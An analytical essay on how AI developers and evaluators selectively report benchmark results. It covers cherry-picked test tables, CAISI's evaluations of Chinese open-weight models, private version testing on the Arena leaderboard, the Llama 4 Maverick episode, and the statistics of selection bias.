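| Long documents | 70% | 75% | −5 | no |
| Factual recall | 56% | 58% | −2 | no |
| Writing | 63% | 69% | −6 | no |

Model A averages 84% on the four published tests and Model B averages 79%, but on all ten tests A averages 65% and B 69%. A sceptic who reran the published tests would get the same scores and find nothing wrong. B's developer could likewise publish only its results on long coding projects, cybersecurity, abstract puzzles and writing, where B leads by 13 points on average.

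Whether the company did anything wrong depends on how it chose the four tests, which the published table doesn't show. If it sells a mathematics tutor and chose them before seeing any results, it reported what its customers need to know. But it reported selectively if it ran all ten and kept the best.

Choosing which benchmarks to publish by their results can also make a model appear better than an equally good rival. If both models score near 80% on ten separate tests, with a different sample of 200 questions for each model, the gap between them on any one test has a standard error of 4 points, as calculated earlier. Assuming the gaps are normally distributed, the four most favorable to one model will average 0.89 standard errors above zero. A company that published only those four results could therefore expect to show a lead of about 3.6 points over an equally good model.

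### What developers highlighted in 2025

The best evidence on which benchmarks developers choose to publish comes from Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. They recorded every benchmark named in the main launch announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, and found 231 different ones. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most common, the competition-mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the releases, but the fifteenth most common appeared in only 16.0%. Readers comparing two models from their announcements will often find few benchmarks in common.

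These percentages count each benchmark once, however many releases report it. AIME 2025, for example, is one benchmark out of 231 even though nearly half the releases featured it. The 63.2% figure therefore understates how likely a typical row in a launch table is to be a familiar test.

Developers also disagreed about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A developer can relabel a good coding score to fill a gap elsewhere in its table.

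Companies increasingly write the tests as well. Baack and colleagues found that 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%, and industry's share was 64.5% among the new tests that Western developers highlighted. "Industry" covers any company, so these authors did not necessarily work for the developer whose model was tested. However, developers created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models.

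The study also links the choice of tests to claims about AGI. In 74.5% of releases, developers highlighted at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, MMMU (which adds images) and Humanity's Last Exam. MMMU and MMLU-Pro aim to track progress toward "Expert AGI", which the source they cite defines as matching the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The definition doesn't specify which adults or how many tasks. Humanity's Last Exam was first going to be called "Humanity's Last Stand", although it also warns that a high score would not by itself suggest AGI. The tests cover a narrower range of subjects than such language implies. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, and chemistry and physics make up 90% of GPQA Diamond.

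Baack and colleagues conclude that developers who highlight these tests imply that their models are approaching AGI and could replace workers. This conclusion is much less certain than the counts. The people who made the tests wrote the language about AGI, and a developer may publish a GPQA Diamond score because its rivals do. These five tests are also among the few that appear in enough announcements to allow a comparison.

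The study cannot show that developers hid bad results. It excluded system cards and technical papers, where developers often publish more scores, and it covered only one year, so it cannot show whether developers have become more or less selective. One author assigned the tests to categories, though the others reviewed the work, and Bohacek used to work for Google DeepMind, whose parent company is one of the 11 developers. The most important missing information is which tests the developers ran but never published. Without it, nobody can tell whether a company chose its tests by their results or by their subject.

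Much of the variety has innocent explanations. A company that sells a coding agent should not publish the same table of results as one that sells an image model. Old tests also become less useful and need replacing. Of the benchmarks in the study, 28.1% were released in 2025, and one released in November had little time to be adopted. All 12 tests of strategic planning by AI agents were released that year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which applied a statistical test across many models, found no significant evidence of strategic reporting.

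Developers do not seem to choose benchmarks mainly for their quality. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions of that benchmark in the 2025 announcements came after this criticism.

An outsider can reduce the effect of one company's choice of benchmarks by keeping only those that several companies use. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took five release reports from 2026 and kept the benchmarks that at least two of them cited. This method cannot correct for a subject that every developer leaves out. For example, none of the 231 benchmarks in the 2025 announcements addressed safety or social bias.

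### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of tests

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. CAISI (2026) concluded that, on DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI said it had committed to its set of tests in advance and had not selected any by their results.

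| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
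| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | no result | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 90% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall rating | | 1260 | 749 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI ran the model on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and scored it at 90% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 90.1% that DeepSeek (2026) had published. The match means that false scores do not explain the discrepancy, and it suggests that CAISI had set the model up properly, at least for answering questions.

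Most of the discrepancy comes from three tests missing from DeepSeek's results: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. On these, V4 Pro averaged 41% and Opus 4.6 averaged 56%. On the other six, V4 Pro averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%. The two models look equal on those six alone, which is roughly how they look in DeepSeek's table.

CAISI calculated the overall ratings with a method based on item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Here the models are the students. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

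p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so a given increase in ability multiplies a model's odds by the same factor on every task, however hard. CAISI scaled the ratings so that a gain of 200 points triples the odds.

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points (1260 − 800). Odds of success triple with every 200 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). This is slightly too low because the factor of three is rounded. CAISI's later reports describe 400 points as a tenfold increase, which gives about 14. Using 12.5, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, and a 58% chance on a task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 199 points, so it would have a 75% chance where V4 Pro has an even chance.

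A twelvefold difference in odds sounds larger than any difference in the table of scores. On PortBench, for example, scores of 78% and 44% give an odds ratio of only about 4.5. This is partly because a benchmark mixes tasks near the models' limits with tasks that are easy or impossible for both models, which shrink the overall difference. The rating is also calculated as if one general ability accounted for a model's results on every test. That is a poor fit for V4 Pro, which matches Opus 4.6 on most of the tests and trails it by a wide margin on the rest. The eight-month lag is therefore an average that depends on how much weight subjects such as cybersecurity and abstract puzzles are given. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally.

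The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's scores. DeepSeek itself wrote that the model's reasoning trailed the leading models "by approximately 3 to 6 months". DeepSeek's main table compares V4 Pro with five rivals on 22 measures, and V4 Pro ranks first on only three. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, took the stated lag as a concession that roughly agrees with other estimates of a seven-month American lead. DeepSeek's stated lag was therefore closer to the eight months CAISI measured than the two-month figure suggests.

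There is also no evidence that DeepSeek withheld bad results. It could not have published a PortBench score, because CAISI built that test and keeps it private. DeepSeek could have included a test of cybersecurity or abstract puzzles, but nobody outside the company knows whether it ran one. The comparison shows that DeepSeek's table was unrepresentative of a wider set of abilities, but not why.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

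Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, also trace the large rating gap to those three tests, and they find a problem with each. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest statistically, PortBench is private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 by a different method from the official leaderboard. The scoring difference is the least serious problem, since CAISI used the same method for every model in its table.

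PortBench's questions are private, which is both its main strength and its main weakness. DeepSeek could not have trained its model on them, so a high score would have been hard to fake. But outsiders cannot check the questions for mistakes or see whether they resemble the kind of work American companies train their models on. CAISI had promised a detailed description but had not published one when it released the results.

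Brand and Lambert also object to the harness. CAISI gave every model the same simple tools and a fixed limit on text, whereas developers train their models to work in richer products such as Claude Code. That can penalise some models more than others. SWE-bench Verified, which both DeepSeek and CAISI used, gives some idea of the effect. DeepSeek's table has V4 Pro at 80.6% and Opus 4.6 at 80.8%, while CAISI scored them at 74% and 79%, so the gap grew from 0.2 points to five on the same test. Chance may account for some of this, and CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers'. Still, the choice of tests was not the only difference between the two sets of results.

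The rating method has its own uncertainty. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning that item response theory estimates the properties of questions poorly when only about 30 test takers have answered them, and CAISI had 35 models. CAISI's published margins of error, about 28 points either way for both V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, are far too small to explain a gap of 460 points. But these margins do not account for the possibility that the tests were poorly chosen.

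CAISI, a US government agency, also has an interest in the result, and a national interest can influence the choice of tests just as a commercial one can. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap between the US and China where CAISI's shows a widening one. However, CAISI published the results of the four tests on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6, called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests.

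Most other estimates of the lag are shorter than eight months, but none supports a lag of only two months. The estimates also cover different subjects. Brand and Lambert cite Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks and has put open models three to seven months behind since early 2025. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested only cybersecurity, places V4 Pro about five months behind on short tasks, though the model did worse in a long simulated attack on a company network.

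CAISI's advance commitment is valuable, but it applied to one evaluation at a time. In November 2025, CAISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on a set that included MMLU-Pro and two cybersecurity tests. None of these three was among the nine it used for V4 Pro. Replacing outdated tests is good practice, but the evaluator choosing the new ones already knows where earlier Chinese models were weak, and may unintentionally favour tests that expose those weaknesses. A dated public list, with a rule for replacing tests, would better protect against this bias.

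### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI found a similar pattern two months later in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. Z.ai described it as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, and as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in capability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but disputes the comparison with Claude. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 61% and the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in May. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

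CAISI again reproduced the published scores it checked, which were Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. But this time GLM-5.2 also trailed on a well-known public test, scoring 12 points below Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, so a reader could have doubted Z.ai's comparison without a secret test.

The assessment also shows how easily an evaluator could have produced an unfair result, because the model scored 5–10% lower without the prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, which CAISI used. On cybersecurity, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and AISI reached the same conclusion on its short tasks. That agreement makes national bias a less likely explanation for the cybersecurity result, though Britain is not neutral between the US and China. The overall lags of eight months for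 V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2 do not show that China was catching up, because CAISI no longer reported ARC-AGI-2 and had added a new cybersecurity test.

Independent testers' choices matter as much as developers' choices. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published 35 results for its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and that none covered cybersecurity or long documents. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on Artificial Analysis's index, while a preliminary calculation with Epoch AI's method gave 4.4 to 5.3 months. Neither organisation developed the model, but the estimates differ by a factor of about three, largely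 because the indexes use different tests and weights.

All three cases involve Chinese developers, so they cannot show whether American companies choose their tests more fairly. To find out, an evaluator, preferably one outside the US, would need to repeat the exercise with an American company's launch table.

### Choosing results for a chart

An evaluator that commits to its tests in advance can still choose which ones to chart after seeing the results. CAISI's chart of its V4 Pro findings has two panels. The left panel shows benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, where the model looks roughly level with American ones. The right panel is captioned as showing benchmarks from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". CAISI committed to the overall suite in advance, according to the caption, but that commitment did not cover which results to show in the panel. The full table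 is on the same page, but someone who saw only the chart could easily miss that V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests.

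## Reporting the best of many versions

Besides choosing which benchmarks to publish, a company can choose which version of its model to enter. Near the end of development it usually has several candidates, built from the same base with different data or settings. If it tests them all and publishes only the highest score, that score will tend to be too high, even if every test was fair. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a public website that ranks AI models by users' votes.

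### From votes to a rating

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting works. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two models, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting.

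A simple win rate would reward a model for meeting weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method also common in sports rankings. If models i and j have ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the chance that i wins a vote is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

This is the same kind of curve that CAISI used for its ratings, with an opponent in place of a task. Arena's software finds the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most likely. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 400 points to winning 91%. The ratings can compare two models even if they were never matched against each other. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C equally often, A's rating is 200 points above C's, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

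The ratings are uncertain because they rest on a limited number of votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, calculate that the rating of a model facing equally strong opponents has a standard error of 347.4/√n points after n votes, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

### How much of the winner's score is luck

Suppose a company enters N versions of a model. Their true ratings have a standard deviation of s, and each measured rating includes random error with a standard deviation of e. If the errors are independent of the true ratings, the variances add, so the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).

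The highest of N measured ratings will on average be c·√(s² + e²) above the versions' average, where c is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 versions, c is about 2.0. Some of the winner's advantage is real, because better versions are more likely to win, and some is luck. Luck contributes e² of the total variance s² + e², and with normal distributions it accounts for the same share of the winner's advantage, on average. The winner's score therefore overstates its true rating by

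c·√(s² + e²) × e²/(s² + e²) = c·e²/√(s² + e²)

With s = 20 and e = 10, the best of 27 versions scores about 45 points above the average version. About 36 of those points are real and 9 are luck. The table gives other cases, all with 27 versions.

| True spread between versions (s) | Votes per version | Winner's score above average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical versions) | 3,000 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
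| 5 | 3,000 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 46 | 35 | 11 |

The more the versions differ in quality, the higher the winner scores and the less its score depends on luck. A large gain from testing many versions therefore comes mostly from finding one that Arena's voters prefer. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reached a similar figure for luck by resampling real Arena votes. He projects that a developer entering 27 equally good versions would gain about 10 points if each received 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch.

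A real gain with voters may still be a poor predictor of gains in anything else. In the example with s = 20 and e = 10, the winner is 1.8 standard deviations better than average at pleasing voters (36/20). If pleasing voters has a correlation of 0.2 with usefulness at work, the winner is only 0.36 standard deviations more useful than average. A company that chooses its version by Arena votes could easily end up with one that voters like much more than average but that is barely more useful at work.

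The formula also assumes that each version's luck is independent. That is reasonable on Arena, where versions meet different users and prompts, but less so on a fixed benchmark, where all versions answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that 27 related versions would need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. Hidden versions may not be the main problem on fixed benchmarks. Yang and Chen also examined 394 claims that one model was better than the next one down on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed benchmarks, and found that 391 lacked statistical support before any allowance for hidden testing.

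Collecting more votes removes only the luck that comes from sampling them. Many benchmarks use an AI model as the judge instead of people, and a judge's quirks stay the same however many answers it grades. In Messing's projection, the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 41 points at 3,464 comparisons with one AI judge and one prompt, but only 7 if the benchmark averaged results across three judges and five prompts.

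### What Singh and colleagues found

Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. These public records left out private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They asked each anonymous model what it was and who had trained it, and assigned it to a company if its answers were consistent.

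"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 27 private versions from Meta on Arena's main leaderboard shortly before Meta released Llama 4 in April. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. The counts rely on models' responses about who made them, which can be wrong, but dozens of responses such as "Llama, trained by Meta" make the count for Meta fairly convincing.

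Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores of the 27 versions Meta tested, so they could not show that Meta published the best one. Some of the 27 may also have been models of different sizes, or early drafts not intended for release. Yet Yang and Chen write that Meta tested 27 versions and released the best, and Messing describes the case similarly.

To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of roughly 20 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. A lucky result can therefore move a model several places,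 even if it barely changes how often people prefer its answers.

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies received much more data from Arena than others. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Another 41 models, which were fully open source, received 8.9%. The inequality looks smaller per model. The average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average fully open-source one.

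Private testing increases a company's share of prompts because each version brings in more. In Cohere's own tests, its share rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. The prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. In January, 7.3% of the prompts Cohere's models had received in December 2024 appeared again word for word.

The researchers then tested whether training on Arena data helps. They trained three copies of a Cohere model with different proportions of that data and compared each with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. GPT-4o judged the answers.

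| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model learned the peculiarities of Arena instead of improving in general. But MMLU is a poor check on that, because a model could become much better at answering open-ended requests from real people without learning more facts. Testing the three copies on conversations from another chat service would have been more informative.

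Many of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, which develops models that compete on Arena. The others came from universities and a nonprofit institute. The Cohere researchers disclose their affiliation prominently and explain that they began investigating after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary ones. Cohere would benefit if people trusted Arena less, or if Arena gave Cohere's models more exposure. This is a good reason to check the paper's interpretation closely, but it casts little doubt on the counts of private models, which the paper lists by code name.

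### Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena mainly argues that private testing has little effect on scores. It estimates that a developer gains about 11 points by testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, and that this gain disappears as new users vote.

The selection formula supports the figure of 11 points. For 50 versions, c is about 2.25, so luck would add 14 points to the winner's score if the versions were identical, 11 if their true ratings had a standard deviation of 5 points, and 4 if the standard deviation were 20. Singh and colleagues give 56 points for the last case and call all of it bias. With the exact value of c, the winner would score about 47 points above average, and 43 of those points would come from its higher true rating. Singh and colleagues' complaint that companies with more access to testing can find better versions is fair,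 but describing the whole gain as a distortion of the score is misleading.

Arena is also right that new votes remove the effect of luck, though perhaps not as quickly as it suggests. A rating based only on new votes would be free of this bias, because those votes are independent of the luck that made a version win. But if Arena combines old and new votes, the bias fades gradually. After 2,000 more votes, a version chosen on 3,000 would still have about 60% of the points it gained by luck. Most of the publicity comes at launch, when the score is least reliable.

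Arena's criticism of the simulation is stronger. Singh and colleagues drew simulated ratings from a distribution with an average of 1200 to show how the best score rises with the number of versions. Arena objects that the size of the rise depends on the variance, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. They also report the result inconsistently, giving the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. The measured ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the larger gain and about 27 points to produce the smaller. Nobody outside Meta knows how much its 27 versions differed, so neither figure is much use for estimating Llama 4's gain.

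LMArena correctly points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the results are no evidence of a real difference. But the researchers knew the copies were identical. Their point was that a company able to enter the same model twice and keep the better score would gain from the noise. If each copy's score has a standard error of about 10 points, the expected gain is about 6 points.

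Arena says that the 112% gain on ArenaHard from training on Arena data isn't evidence about Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge. This is strictly correct, and Singh and colleagues did not enter the three trained models in the live voting. However, Arena's own researchers published ArenaHard, and its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. The training would therefore probably help on Arena too, though not necessarily as much, because it may raise ratings from GPT-4o, the AI judge, more than ratings from people.

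The two sides also disagree about open models, mostly because they count different things. Arena objects to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and says the true share of open models is 40.9%. The paper's shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer may test as many versions as Arena has capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues' list also shows OpenAI and xAI testing fewer than Cohere in early 2025, though Cohere entered some of its models for the study. Arena adds that it published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier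 policy had not made this clear and that some small laboratories may not have known they could.

### Arena's rules and investors

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit how many versions each company could test at a time, to three for example. Arena adopted neither proposal. Under its May 2025 policy (LMArena (2025)), Arena would label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in, but only if the company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel.

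The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, closes that gap by marking a model's score as "preliminary" if Arena tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has "enough" new votes, but the policy doesn't specify how many. Developers can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is complete. They can't stop the test of a model that is already public. The policy doesn't require them to disclose how many versions they tried.

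Arena now waits for at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it treats a rating as stable. In May 2025 it usually waited for 3,000, though it could stop earlier if the rating was precise enough. With s = 20, luck would add about 11 points to the rating of the best of 27 versions at the new minimum, compared with 4 points at 3,000 votes. This makes the broader use of the "preliminary" label more important.

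Arena has also tightened its rules on what it lists. A company can have a score published shortly before a model's release if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ. This rule was already in Arena's April 30 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask companies to disclose how many versions they tested and to provide a record showing that they settled the list before seeing any results. The record matters because a company can use the votes on one batch of versions to design the next, and no formula that assumes a fixed set of versions can correct for that. Alternatively, a leaderboard could use one set of votes to choose the version and another to score it. Arena could do this by discarding all votes cast before the version's release.

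Arena has become a large business with its own interest in these rules. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, in a round led by Felicis and the University of California's investment arm, according to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June, all from a paid evaluation service. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that a further round in October, led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, valued it at $3.1 billion.

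AI developers are likely customers for Arena's paid evaluations and benefit from private testing, so Arena has a financial reason to keep allowing it. Some of Arena's investors also have stakes in the companies it ranks. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed has invested in Anthropic. There is no evidence that either investor has influenced a ranking. Arena also has a strong reason to protect its credibility, because a discredited leaderboard would attract fewer voters and customers.

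### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In its launch announcement, Meta reported an Arena score of 1417, enough for second place, for an "experimental chat version" of the model. People who downloaded Maverick received a different version.

Arena responded within days in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). It said that Meta had not been clear enough about its entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a special version tuned to please human judges. It also said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the downloadable version of Maverick to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

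Luck in choosing among versions can't explain a fall of 30 places. Even with 27 identical versions and only 1,000 votes each, luck would add about 22 points to the best one's score, and in Cohere's test a gap of 38 points covered nine places. Voters must have found one Maverick substantially more appealing than the other. New votes for the experimental version would not have closed the gap, because its score was probably accurate for that version.

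Arena was also partly at fault. It later wrote that it had only ever published results for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with its listing of a customised version that the public could not download.

Meta said little in its published defence about entering a special version of its model in a ranking. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI group, denied that Meta had trained its models on test questions. Outside testers had also struggled to reproduce Meta's results, and he blamed differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Faulty hosting can lower scores, as Epoch AI found with other models. But both of his claims could be true of a company that also entered a special version in a ranking. When asked about the special version, a Meta spokesperson told The Verge only that the company experiments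 with all kinds of custom versions.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, conceded in a Financial Times interview published in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Briefly's *Yann LeCun* reports that this involved versions of both Maverick and Scout.

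LeCun was senior enough to know what had happened, and his statement damaged a company where he had worked for more than a decade. But he was leaving on bad terms to found a start-up, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes, and he disagreed with Meta's emphasis on language models. The experimental Maverick is independent confirmation of part of his account. The rest is difficult to check because Meta has not published a list of which version it used for each test.

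His account is also direct evidence of intent, which counts of private versions can't provide. It is less clear whose interest the practice served. Meta gave the Llama models away, so it had no direct sales to gain, though it did want developers to adopt them. The team may have been trying to impress its own management as much as the public. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. That suggests Zuckerberg had not approved the practice, although he may just have been angry that the launch had failed.

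### Different versions for different tests

Using a different version of a model for each benchmark is a separate fault from testing many versions and releasing the best. Suppose a company tests each of three versions of a model on three benchmarks. The scores in this example are hypothetical.

| Version | Chat | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 65% | 72% |
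| B | 70% | 80% | 65% | 72% |
| C | 65% | 65% | 85% | 72% |
| Best score on each test | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |

If the company releases version A and publishes A's scores, customers can get a model that scores 90% on chat and can see that it is weaker at coding. Publishing the bottom row under a single name would describe a model that doesn't exist, with an average of 85% when every actual version averages 72%.

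The gain can be large even if the versions differ only slightly. Suppose 27 versions take nine tests, and the versions' scores on each test have a standard deviation of 3 points. If a version's results on different tests are independent, the versions' averages have a standard deviation of only 3/√9, or 1 point. The version with the best average would then score about 2 points above a typical one (c = 2.0), while choosing the best version separately for each test would add about 6 points to every score. In practice, a version that does well on one test often does well on others, which narrows the difference between these two gains.

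Repeating the tests doesn't solve the problem either. If luck raised a winning version's score, a new test will usually give a lower one. But all three scores in the bottom row of the table above could be exactly right, and a tester who had all three versions would reproduce them. The discrepancy appears only when someone runs every test on the single version that customers receive.

The labels determine whether such a table is false or only unrepresentative. Meta's announcement described the version behind the Arena score as experimental, so a careful reader could have suspected that it differed from the one available to download. If other scores came from versions that Meta did not identify, as LeCun's account implies, those scores were false as descriptions of the named model. OpenAI has also released a model that differed from the version it had tested, but that doesn't mean it used a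 different version for each test.

Arena's requirement for written confirmation should prevent another entry like the experimental Maverick, but Arena can check only the model a company submits. It cannot tell which version produced the company's coding or mathematics scores. To rule out a mixture of versions, a developer would have to publish an exact version identifier beside every score and keep that version available for outsiders to test.

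## Testing one system and selling another

Even if a developer names the exact version behind every score, it can test that version under conditions few customers will have. It can give the model a better harness, more time to reason or more attempts, or remove the product's safety filters. Developers often disclose some of this in footnotes, but far fewer people read the footnotes than see the score.

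### One company's best run beside another's

In footnotes to the score table in its GPT-6 Astra launch post, OpenAI says it ran its models in its research environment or through the interface it sells to software developers, and warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% without its production safeguards. The version that went on sale refuses to write such attacks. Removing the safeguards is the right way to measure a danger, because safeguards can fail, but the score doesn't describe what a customer can do with the product.

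The table also gives the best score at any reasoning effort, so chance can raise the reported result. If six effort settings were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 2.5 points too high on average.

Developers often take rivals' scores from other sources instead of running the tests themselves. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published within one week in September 2026. Google took most of its competitors' scores from what those competitors had reported. Meta mixed its own runs with public leaderboards and rivals' announcements, and OpenAI's table repeated whole rows of numbers from Anthropic's. Marie doesn't object to reusing published scores, but warns that the new model gets a fresh run with the newest harness and the highest effort, while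 its rivals may get an older result from a weaker setup.

The same model can therefore have very different scores in different companies' tables.

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table | OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer), Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% | 70.2% |
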